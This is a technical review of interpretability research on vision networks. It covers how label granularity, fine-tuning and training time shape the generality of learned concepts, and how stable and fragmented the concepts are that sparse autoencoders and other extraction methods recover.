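A network trained only to decide whether a photograph shows an animal can rely on fur, eyes and legs for most images, and separating poodles from spaniels does not lower its loss. If the labels include both breeds, the loss stays high until the network's features differ between them.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, proved a version of this for a small convolutional network and artificial images made of patches. In an easy image of a cat, some patches contain a feature that all cats share and others contain a feature of one breed. In a hard image, the shared feature is missing. A network trained on easy images labeled only "cat" or "dog" misclassifies a substantial share of hard images, even after very long training. If the same training images have breed labels instead, the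 network classifies nearly all easy and hard images correctly.

Weight updates shrink as the gap between prediction and target, *p* − *t*, gets smaller. With 50 equally common breeds, the shared feature appears in every easy cat image but each breed's feature appears in only one in 50, so the network learns the shared feature much faster. Under coarse labels, the shared feature soon closes the gap, and the updates almost stop before the breed features have grown. Under breed labels, the shared feature cannot close the gap because it does not distinguish one breed from another.

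Hong and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 networks on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet. They kept the images the same but took the labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy. They then fine-tuned each network by continuing its training on a new task, classifying the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Classes in the first training | ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning |
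|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |

A network trained on ImageNet alone reached 77.9%, so the larger collection did not help when its labels were too coarse. This suggests that networks learn features from fine labels that they do not learn from coarse ones. However, accuracy after fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about concepts, because fine-tuning also changes the features.

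Training on more classes helps only up to a point. Hong and colleagues trained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, using labels from different levels of a biological hierarchy, and then fine-tuned them to recognise 11 broad groups. The error was lowest with an intermediate number of classes. Random class labels gave the worst results, so the classes have to follow visual differences that matter for the later task.

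A network can also keep distinctions that its labels do not require. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs until the feature vectors of each pair had nearly collapsed to a point. Within each pair, the two original classes still formed separate clusters, even after 1,000 passes through the data. A linear classifier trained on labels reconstructed from these clusters reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as ordinary training.

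The two results are compatible because airplanes and dogs share few visual features. A network can hardly recognise a class that combines them without recognising each one, whereas fur and a muzzle may be enough to recognise both a poodle and a spaniel as dogs. The experiment shows that merging labels does not automatically merge concepts, but breeds within a "dog" class might not stay as separate as airplanes and dogs did.

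Standard ImageNet labels have the opposite limitation, since they separate dog breeds but never group them as dogs. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) gave each image labels at several levels, and the networks trained on them reproduced classic patterns in how people generalise from examples.

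### Training on two to 64 classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026) ran the most thorough test of coarse labels in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes instead of 1,000.

The classes were built by passing about 1.26 million images through an existing network, such as CLIP, and applying PCA to the resulting vectors. Splitting the images at the median of the first component gave two classes, splitting them on the second as well gave four, and using six components gave 64. With three components, an image above the median on the first and third but below it on the second has the code 101, which places it in one of eight classes. The first CLIP component separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The existing network supplied only these labels,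 and every new network started from random weights.

Most of the experiments used a convolutional network similar to AlexNet, with three random seeds for each number of classes. Mehta and Bonner also trained ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-B/16, with one seed each. Within each architecture, the images and training recipe stayed the same, and only the labels and the size of the final classifier changed.

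The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with brains and human judgements. For each pair of images, this method calculates the distance between the network's two activation patterns (one minus their correlation). It does the same for brain responses or human judgements, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. For example, a network's distances for gorilla–cat, gorilla–engine and cat–engine might be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, while the human distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Gorilla–cat is the closest pair in both lists, but the other two pairs are in the opposite order, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

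The brain data came from scans of eight people and electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the data at least as well as the 1,000-class network. In early visual areas, training made little difference, and an untrained network matched the macaques' primary visual cortex best.

The difference was larger for human judgements. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million trials in which about 12,000 people chose the odd one out of three pictures, covering 1,854 kinds of object. A network trained on eight CLIP-based classes agreed with people better than every public model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. It also matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the kinds of object. The average improvement was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

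All three larger architectures showed the same general pattern, although Mehta and Bonner evaluated the ViT-B/16 after only 20 of its 90 scheduled training passes. Even with only 10,000 training images, coarsely trained networks agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

Using few classes was not enough by itself, because it also matters where the boundaries between classes lie, as in the iNaturalist experiment. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixels, the trained network agreed less with higher visual areas than an untrained network did. Classes taken from WordNet gave better agreement with human judgements than 1,000-class training only when there were ten or more of them. Eight handmade classes, made by combining three distinctions (natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor), also gave better agreement with human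 judgements than 1,000-class training, but did slightly worse than the CLIP-based classes.

### Broader concepts or a different arrangement

Mehta and Bonner compared whole layers of activations without extracting concepts, so their results show that objects are arranged differently, but not that the concepts are broader.

The similarity between two activations can change a great deal while the network's concepts stay the same. Let *d* be a direction for dogs in general, *g*₁ one for poodles and *g*₂ one for spaniels, all perpendicular and of length 1. If a poodle has the activation *d* + *g*₁ and a spaniel *d* + *g*₂, the cosine between them is 0.5. If coarse training doubles the dog component, the activations become 2*d* + *g*₁ and 2*d* + *g*₂, and the cosine rises to 0.8, but the network still has the same three concepts, each as general as before. The cosine would also have risen if the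 breed directions had disappeared, but then the remaining concept would be more general than the ones it replaced.

In one of the study's additional tests, Mehta and Bonner fitted a linear model that could give each network feature more or less weight in predicting brain responses. Networks trained on as few as eight classes then came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it, but coarse training no longer gave a clear advantage. This result favours the first possibility, that the 1,000-class network contains much of the same information with different emphasis. However, the test covered only brain responses, and two networks can predict these equally well without having learned the same concepts.

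In another test, reducing the 1,000-class network to its leading principal components did not reproduce the coarse network's agreement with brains or people, so coarse training does not simply keep the 1,000-class network's strongest directions and discard the rest.

The human comparison fits the suggestion that breed labels push dog concepts apart, since the coarsely trained networks grouped animals, food and vehicles more tightly. Coarse training might also make individual features easier to read, because networks whose coarse similarities were more human-like had more readable features in the click study. Mehta and Bonner plan to release their networks, so researchers could test both ideas by extracting concepts from the coarse and 1,000-class versions of one architecture.

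### Concepts from layer to layer

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, examined concepts more directly by naming individual neurons. They studied four public vision transformers of the same size: one trained on class labels, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

Their labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, starts with about 113,000 images and a list of 20,000 common English words. It records which images activate a neuron most strongly and uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image. A word's score for the neuron is

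log(average fit to the neuron's top images) − λ log(fit to images in general),

where the averaging gives more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly. The second term favours words that fit few other images. If "animal" and "zebra" fit a neuron's top images equally well, "zebra" wins. The setting of λ therefore affects how specific the concepts appear.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only neurons whose best score was above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels and late layers about twice as many. In the first layer of the label-trained network, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas labels in late layers usually appeared only once or twice.

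Colours were the most common category in the first layer of all four networks and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 followed much the same order, so the progression does not depend on the small receptive fields of early convolutional layers. The training signal still had some influence. Textures and materials made up almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers, and activities such as golf or cooking made up about a quarter in CLIP's late layers.

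Concepts thus seem to become less general with depth, since green things belong to many more classes than elephants do. But the labels do not measure spatial extent, so a neuron labeled "green" might respond to a small leaf or an entire lawn.

### What changes when a network learns a new task

Dorszewski and colleagues then fine-tuned the ResNet-50 and three of the transformers on two tasks, leaving out MAE. One task was to distinguish 200 bird species, and the other was to distinguish eight types of blood cell under a microscope.

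In the transformers, the number of different neuron labels in late layers generally fell. After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, organisms and activities. After training on birds, colour labels also became more common, but the category that includes birds grew only slightly on average, and most of that growth came from CLIP. DINOv2 changed least, especially on birds, yet it had the highest accuracy on that task (87%), and it may already have had most of the concepts the task required.

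The number of distinct labels can fall without the concepts becoming fewer or broader. A list of common English words has few names for closely related bird species. If 40 neurons learned to recognise 40 kinds of sparrow and all received the label "bird", the number of distinct labels would fall to one even though the concepts had become narrower. The blood-cell results have a similar problem, because the images used for labelling were everyday scenes and objects. A neuron that responds to a particular cell nucleus might be labelled "purple" or "dotted". Relabelling the neurons with bird or cell images and a specialist vocabulary would show how much of the decline comes from fewer or broader concepts.

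Some methods adapt a network without changing its weights. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, studied one that adds a few learned vectors to the inputs of CLIP's image and text networks. They applied the same sparse autoencoder before and after adaptation, on 11 image datasets. For each class, they counted how many of the autoencoder's dictionary entries were among the most active both before and after adaptation, only before, or only after. The table gives the averages per class for three of the datasets.

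| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Active both times | Only before | Only after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Textures (DTD) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

Accuracy on flowers rose by almost 32 points, though the main concepts hardly changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The satellite photographs, which look least like CLIP's usual images, were the main exception.

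This does not contradict the larger changes Dorszewski and colleagues found, because frozen weights limit the new concepts a network can form. The dictionary also came from CLIP before adaptation, so it could not include a completely new concept. Lim and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning. Repeating their comparison on a fully fine-tuned network, with both the old dictionary and a new one, would distinguish new concepts from new uses of existing ones.

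### From textures to classes during training

*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) was an early system for following concepts during training. Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise places and labelled its neurons with CLIP-Dissect at different stages. After one pass through the data, neurons in the last block responded mainly to lines, patterns and textures. Detectors for objects and scenes appeared later. The variety of concepts increased mostly early in training, and the neurons they followed kept roughly the same concepts for the last 30 of the 40 passes.

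To measure variety, they placed neurons and concept words in the same space, found the neuron nearest to each word, and averaged the distances. This average, the "anchor distance", is low when most words have a neuron nearby. It was 0.38 after ordinary training but 0.47 in a run with a fixed, very high learning rate, where the neurons stayed close together. That run reached only 3% accuracy, so it shows the effects of failed training rather than how the learning rate affects concepts in working networks.

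Khan and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it. The adversarially trained model ended with 30 colour detectors in its last block, compared with two in the other model. It had one dog detector, compared with 15. The models looked similar at first but diverged after about five passes through the training data, so the training recipe can affect whether a network moves on from general concepts to class-specific ones.

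In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) measured this progression with sparse autoencoders. They trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 passes and extracted features from its class token at different layers and points in training. They called a feature class-specific if its normalised activation for one class was more than twice that for any other. A superclass feature had to respond to two to ten classes that share an immediate parent in WordNet.

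| Passes | Active features | Class-specific | Superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 (0%) |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 (2%) |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 (3%) |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 (3%) |

The share of class-specific features more than tripled in the first 100 passes but rose by only six percentage points in the next 200. At the end, two-thirds of the features were still neither class-specific nor superclass features. Few features counted as superclass features, partly because the definition is so strict that it would exclude a feature that responds to 20 dog breeds.

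Features also moved between layers. Early in training, the layer where many were most detectable shifted earlier, by up to about 2.5 layers on average. An analyst who examined only one layer could mistake such a move for the feature's disappearance. Features can also change meaning. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) compared features at five points in the training of a large CLIP-style model and found that some came to represent an entirely different concept. Most features already responded to both images and text after 1% of training.

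Concepts can become more or less specific without a change in the number of concepts behind a decision. That number barely varied across Göller and colleagues' checkpoints.

Järve and colleagues also trained their network on ten broad classes. Features in deep layers responded to many classes on ImageNet and to relatively few on the smaller task. This difference could come entirely from the dictionary size and the measure of generality, so the comparison is not a clean test of label granularity. Each dictionary had 960 entries, too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own entry but plenty for ten classes. Label entropy, the measure of generality, also has a lower maximum with ten classes than with 1,000.

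### Comparing the three influences

| Influence | What the comparison held fixed | Evidence about semantic generality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes (Mehta and Bonner) | architecture, images and recipe | indirect: similarity between objects |
| Later task (Dorszewski and colleagues) | architecture and starting weights | indirect: words assigned to neurons |
| Training time (Järve and colleagues) | the whole training run | direct: share of class-specific features |

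The class-label experiment is the best controlled, but the training-time results measure generality most directly. Since most of the increase in class-specific features came within 100 passes, stopping a network very early should matter much more than extending a long run. If ResNet-50 behaves like ViT-Tiny, training it for the improved recipe's 600 passes instead of the original recipe's 90 would make its concepts only slightly more specific. The number of classes cannot explain any difference between the two ResNet-50 models, because both learned the same 1,000 classes.

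The effect of class labels on concepts probably depends on training time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the feature vectors first grouped by the original ten classes, which reflect how the images look, and only later by the labels used in training. The effect of coarse labels may therefore be small at first and grow during training. Mehta and Bonner compared most of their networks after 20 passes, which might be too early to see the full effect.

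Researchers could train one architecture separately on ten WordNet groups and on the original 1,000 classes, with several seeds each, and extract concepts at regular intervals during training with dictionaries of the same size. They would measure generality over the original 1,000 classes for both networks, so that a concept for all dogs would count as equally general in either. They could then fine-tune the ten-group network on dog breeds. If it developed new breed-specific concepts, training on the coarse labels had not produced them. If it only connected existing concepts to the new classes, it had already learned to tell breeds apart without breed labels.

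## When a network stores one concept in several pieces

A network could represent the step from two to three one way for handwritten digits and another way for hands holding up fingers. Sonthalia and colleagues tested such cases in 46 vision networks. In a vision transformer trained on class labels, the direction from two to three for digits matched the one for hands no better than chance. In CLIP, the two directions overlapped only partly.

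### Comparing directions across settings

The counting test used four settings (digits, hands, drawings of dots and rendered spheres), each with 100 images of "two" and 100 of "three". Sonthalia and colleagues took one vector per image from the end of the network. Within each setting, they paired every "two" with a "three", as they had paired clean and dirty images, so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible. The difference vector of each pair should then reflect little besides the number.

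To measure consistency within a setting, they left out one pair, averaged the difference vectors of the others, and took the cosine between that average and the left-out pair's difference vector. They repeated this for every pair and averaged the results. To compare two settings, they averaged all the difference vectors from one and took the cosine between that average and each difference vector from the other. They estimated the chance level using random pairs of images drawn from all settings together.

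Across ten concepts, 99.1% of tests within a setting beat chance, compared with 52.2% of tests between settings. The step from dog to horse carried over between settings, such as from photographs to sketches, in 99.3% of tests, and the step from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6%. The step from two to three carried over in 46.9% of tests, and the step from dry to wet in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an animal's shape and a person's wrinkles look similar in every setting, whereas the number three has no common appearance.

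These percentages also depend on the amount of data. The test for dry and wet had only 30 images per state in each setting, and a concept with more settings had to meet a stricter threshold. Some weak but real overlaps may therefore count as chance.

Two directions can beat chance and still differ. In CLIP, the difference vectors for hands had an average cosine of 0.74 with the direction for hands and 0.26 with the direction for digits. The first value is below 1 because the paired images also differ in ways unrelated to number. This unrelated variation should lower both values by about the same factor, so their ratio, 0.26/0.74 = 0.35, estimates the cosine between the two directions, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. In SigLIP, the same calculation gives 0.39/0.86 = 0.45, or 63 degrees.

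A cosine of 0.35 could arise if about a third of each direction's squared length lay along a shared "two to three" direction and the rest were specific to digits or hands. An extraction method might then return one general concept and several specific ones, and all of them would reflect real structure in the network.

### Which networks share directions between settings

The table shows how many of the 12 ordered pairs of settings beat chance in five networks. The cleanliness test used carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

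| Network | Training signal | Two to three | Clean to dirty | Cosine of hand differences with the digit direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | class labels | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | chance |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | chance |
| MAE | hidden patches | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 | chance |
| CLIP | captions | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0.26 |
| SigLIP | captions | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0.39 |

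Captions are a plausible cause, since the word "three" can accompany a picture of a digit, a hand or three spheres. Differences in the training images may also have contributed. Training on many images does not seem to be enough by itself, because DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion and still had no shared direction for digits and hands.

MAE's direction for dirty kitchens had a cosine of 0.57 with the differences between clean and dirty rooms, compared with 0.25 in CLIP, so MAE does not fit a simple ranking. Dirt may change textures similarly in the kitchens and the rooms, and masked training tends to favour textures.

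Sonthalia and colleagues included convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes but did not report results separately by architecture or size. Comparing their groups would not isolate the effect of the training signal either, because four of the seven networks they class as masked were later trained on labels. One of the supervised networks is a ResNet-50 with the A1 weights, probably the improved-recipe model from the 2023 comparison. The study did not include the original-recipe weights, so it cannot show whether the recipe affects fragmentation.

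Networks with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions between settings. Across the 46 networks, the rank correlation between the two measures of consistency (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.38 for ripe and unripe to 0.89 for dogs and horses. A τ of 0.38 means that the two measures put about 69% of pairs of networks in the same order, and 0.89 means almost 95%.

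Sonthalia and colleagues interpret the trend as networks gradually converging on abstract concepts, but they don't claim a cause. Part of the trend could come from how similarity is measured. If one network's vectors contain less unrelated variation than another's, its cosines will be higher both within and between settings, even if the angles between its directions are no smaller. Correlating the ratio of the two cosines with consistency within settings would test convergence better.

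### When a probe works in a new setting

A direction from one setting can also serve as a probe (a simple classifier) in another. For example, the digit direction can sort pictures of hands into "two" and "three" by which side of a midpoint they fall on. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated the midpoint from five images of each class in the new setting, so only the direction had to transfer. Probes were more accurate in networks whose directions agreed better between settings, with a τ of 0.77 for counting, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for foggy and sunny scenes.

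A probe can work well even when the directions differ a lot. Suppose the averages for "two" and "three" are 2 units apart, and the probe's direction is 70 degrees from the line between them. Along the probe's direction, the averages are 2 × cos 70° ≈ 0.68 units apart. If the images of each class have a standard deviation of 0.2 along that direction, the probe classifies about 96% of them correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.7, accuracy falls to about 69%. Successful transfer therefore shows that two settings share usable information, but not that the network stores the concept only once.

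### Matching concepts between networks

Comparing two networks is also difficult because they may contain the same information but divide it differently. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* gives the example of one network with a single concept for a dog's ears and snout and another with a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts varied independently and by equal amounts, the combined concept would have a correlation of only 0.71 with either separate one. Matching concepts one to one would therefore wrongly suggest that the networks contain different information.

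The paper's main method avoids this. It extracts ten concepts per class from network A by factorising activations, as CRAFT does, and records how strongly each image patch expresses each concept. It then trains a sparse linear regression to predict those strengths from all of network B's activations. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on new images. In the dog example, the regression can add ears and snout together, so the score is 1.

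Two ResNet-18 models trained on bird photographs provided a check. One learned to associate a pink square with the common eider, a duck, and the other learned to ignore the square. The second model could not predict the first one's "pink square" concept (a score of about 0), but it predicted two other eider concepts well.

In comparisons of public ImageNet networks, most concepts scored above 0.6, but some important ones were nearly unique to one network. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer could not reproduce. The regression responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The transformer had a concept for strawberries among other fruit that the ResNet-50 lacked.

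The regression can hide fragmentation. If network B stores "wheel" in three pieces, the regression adds them up and gives a high score. A low one-to-one correlation with a high regression score would suggest that two networks divide the same information differently, although the extraction method could also have caused the division. The results also depend on how many concepts are extracted, since raising the number from 10 to 20 produced disproportionately many dissimilar ones.

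Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each network, they measured how similarly it represents each pair of 22,248 object photographs, then factorised those similarities into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension's universality as its average agreement with its best one-to-one matches in the other networks, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, while independent runs of the same model typically reached 0.84.

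People could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, architecture had no significant effect on universality, though a moderate effect cannot be ruled out. The training task mattered more in a set of ResNet-50 models trained on the same images. Models trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. The dimensions describe whole images, so these results do not cover spatial extent.

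### Retraining the network and refitting the dictionary

A random seed can affect the network's training or the extraction method. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* tested the effect on training by fine-tuning a DINO network on birds twice, with different seeds. The concepts of the two versions had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and MAE. But both versions started from the same pretrained weights, so two networks trained from scratch could differ more.

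Refitting a sparse autoencoder to an unchanged network can alter the concepts much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that dictionaries of 131,000 entries for a language model shared only 30% of their entries across seeds. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured the same problem in vision networks. It paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, and used that average as the stability score. The table shows the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

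| Method | Stability over four runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder, *k* largest amounts | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear and half are new. The average could also be 0.5 if every entry had a match about 60 degrees away, so the full distribution of cosines is more informative.

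The archetypal method requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. To make this practical, it first reduces the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version lets each entry move a short distance from such an average. These constraints keep entries from pointing in directions far from the data, so the dictionaries from separate runs should differ less.

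The high stability may come largely from a shared starting point, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes*. In the published pseudocode, every run starts with the same cluster centres as its dictionary entries, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders start with random entries. In their test, an ordinary dictionary stabilised faster than the archetypal one. A fair test of stability has to start each run with different entries.

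*FaCT* reports scores of 0.76 and 0.70 for two layers of DenseNet-121 across runs with 8, 16 and 32 active entries. These scores are higher than DINOv2's 0.54, but they do not show that convolutional networks have more stable concepts, because the DenseNet-121 runs differed in sparsity and not only in seed.

### Different pieces of the same subspace

An unstable concept can still belong to a stable subspace. For example, a network might represent a car's viewing angle in a plane. One dictionary could have entries for "front" and "side", and another could have entries halfway between them, but both pairs would span the same plane.

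*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in 96 dictionaries for the language model GPT-2. About half of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable entries still spanned similar subspaces in every run. In an artificial test with 100 known features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the other 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

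Recovering the subspace may not be enough to reproduce a concept's effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared how a vision network's output changed when one dictionary entry's contribution was removed and when, separately, the contribution of its closest match in another dictionary was removed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

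In a middle layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed. In a late layer, 70% passed when the dictionaries had 3,072 entries but only 41% when they had 6,144, so individual concepts were harder to reproduce in larger dictionaries. When an entry had a poor match, even a weighted combination of all the other dictionary's entries rarely passed. Two dictionaries can therefore cover similar directions but activate on different patches.

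A concept that recurs across a dictionary's training runs may still come from the dictionary's training method rather than from the network. Two studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than those that keep only the *k* largest activations. But the L1 penalty favours absorption, in which a specific entry takes over cases from a general one, so it could produce the same gap in the general entry in every run.

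### Finding the source of a split

If a dictionary has separate entries for car wheels and bicycle wheels, an analyst could run four tests to look for the source of the split.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the dictionary to the same network from new random starts | The entries change but their span does not | The extractor chose one of several possible divisions |
| | The entries and their span both change | The fit is too unreliable to interpret |
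| | The same two entries return | The network made the split, or the extractor has a consistent bias |
| Change the number of concepts | The entries merge at lower counts | The split depends on the count, though a small dictionary may merge concepts that the network separates |
| | The entries stay separate at every count | The network is a more likely source |
| Retrain the network with new seeds and refit | The split appears in every network | The architecture, recipe or data produces it, or the extractor does |
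| | The split appears in only some networks | It depends on chance in training, if refits of each network agree |
| Test transfer between cars and bicycles | Both have the same wheel direction | The extractor made the split |
| | Each has a consistent direction, but they match no better than chance | The network stores the concept separately |
| | The directions partly overlap | The network has a shared part and specific parts |

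The transfer test is the most informative because it uses no extraction method. The analyst could compare each photograph with a copy in which the wheels are hidden, which gives closer pairs than matching different photographs. But hiding any part of a photograph may shift the activations in a consistent direction, making the two vehicles' wheel directions look alike. The analyst could measure that shift by hiding an equally large area elsewhere in the same photographs, and then subtract it. If the direction for either vehicle is inconsistent, the analyst can conclude little from a failure to transfer.

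The transfer test also works for a concept that breaks up within one image. If the activation map for a car door has holes, the two settings would be the patches inside the holes and the patches around them. If the door direction is the same in both, the network represents the whole door and the dictionary caused the holes. The test requires labelled images but no new networks, so running it before retraining makes sense.
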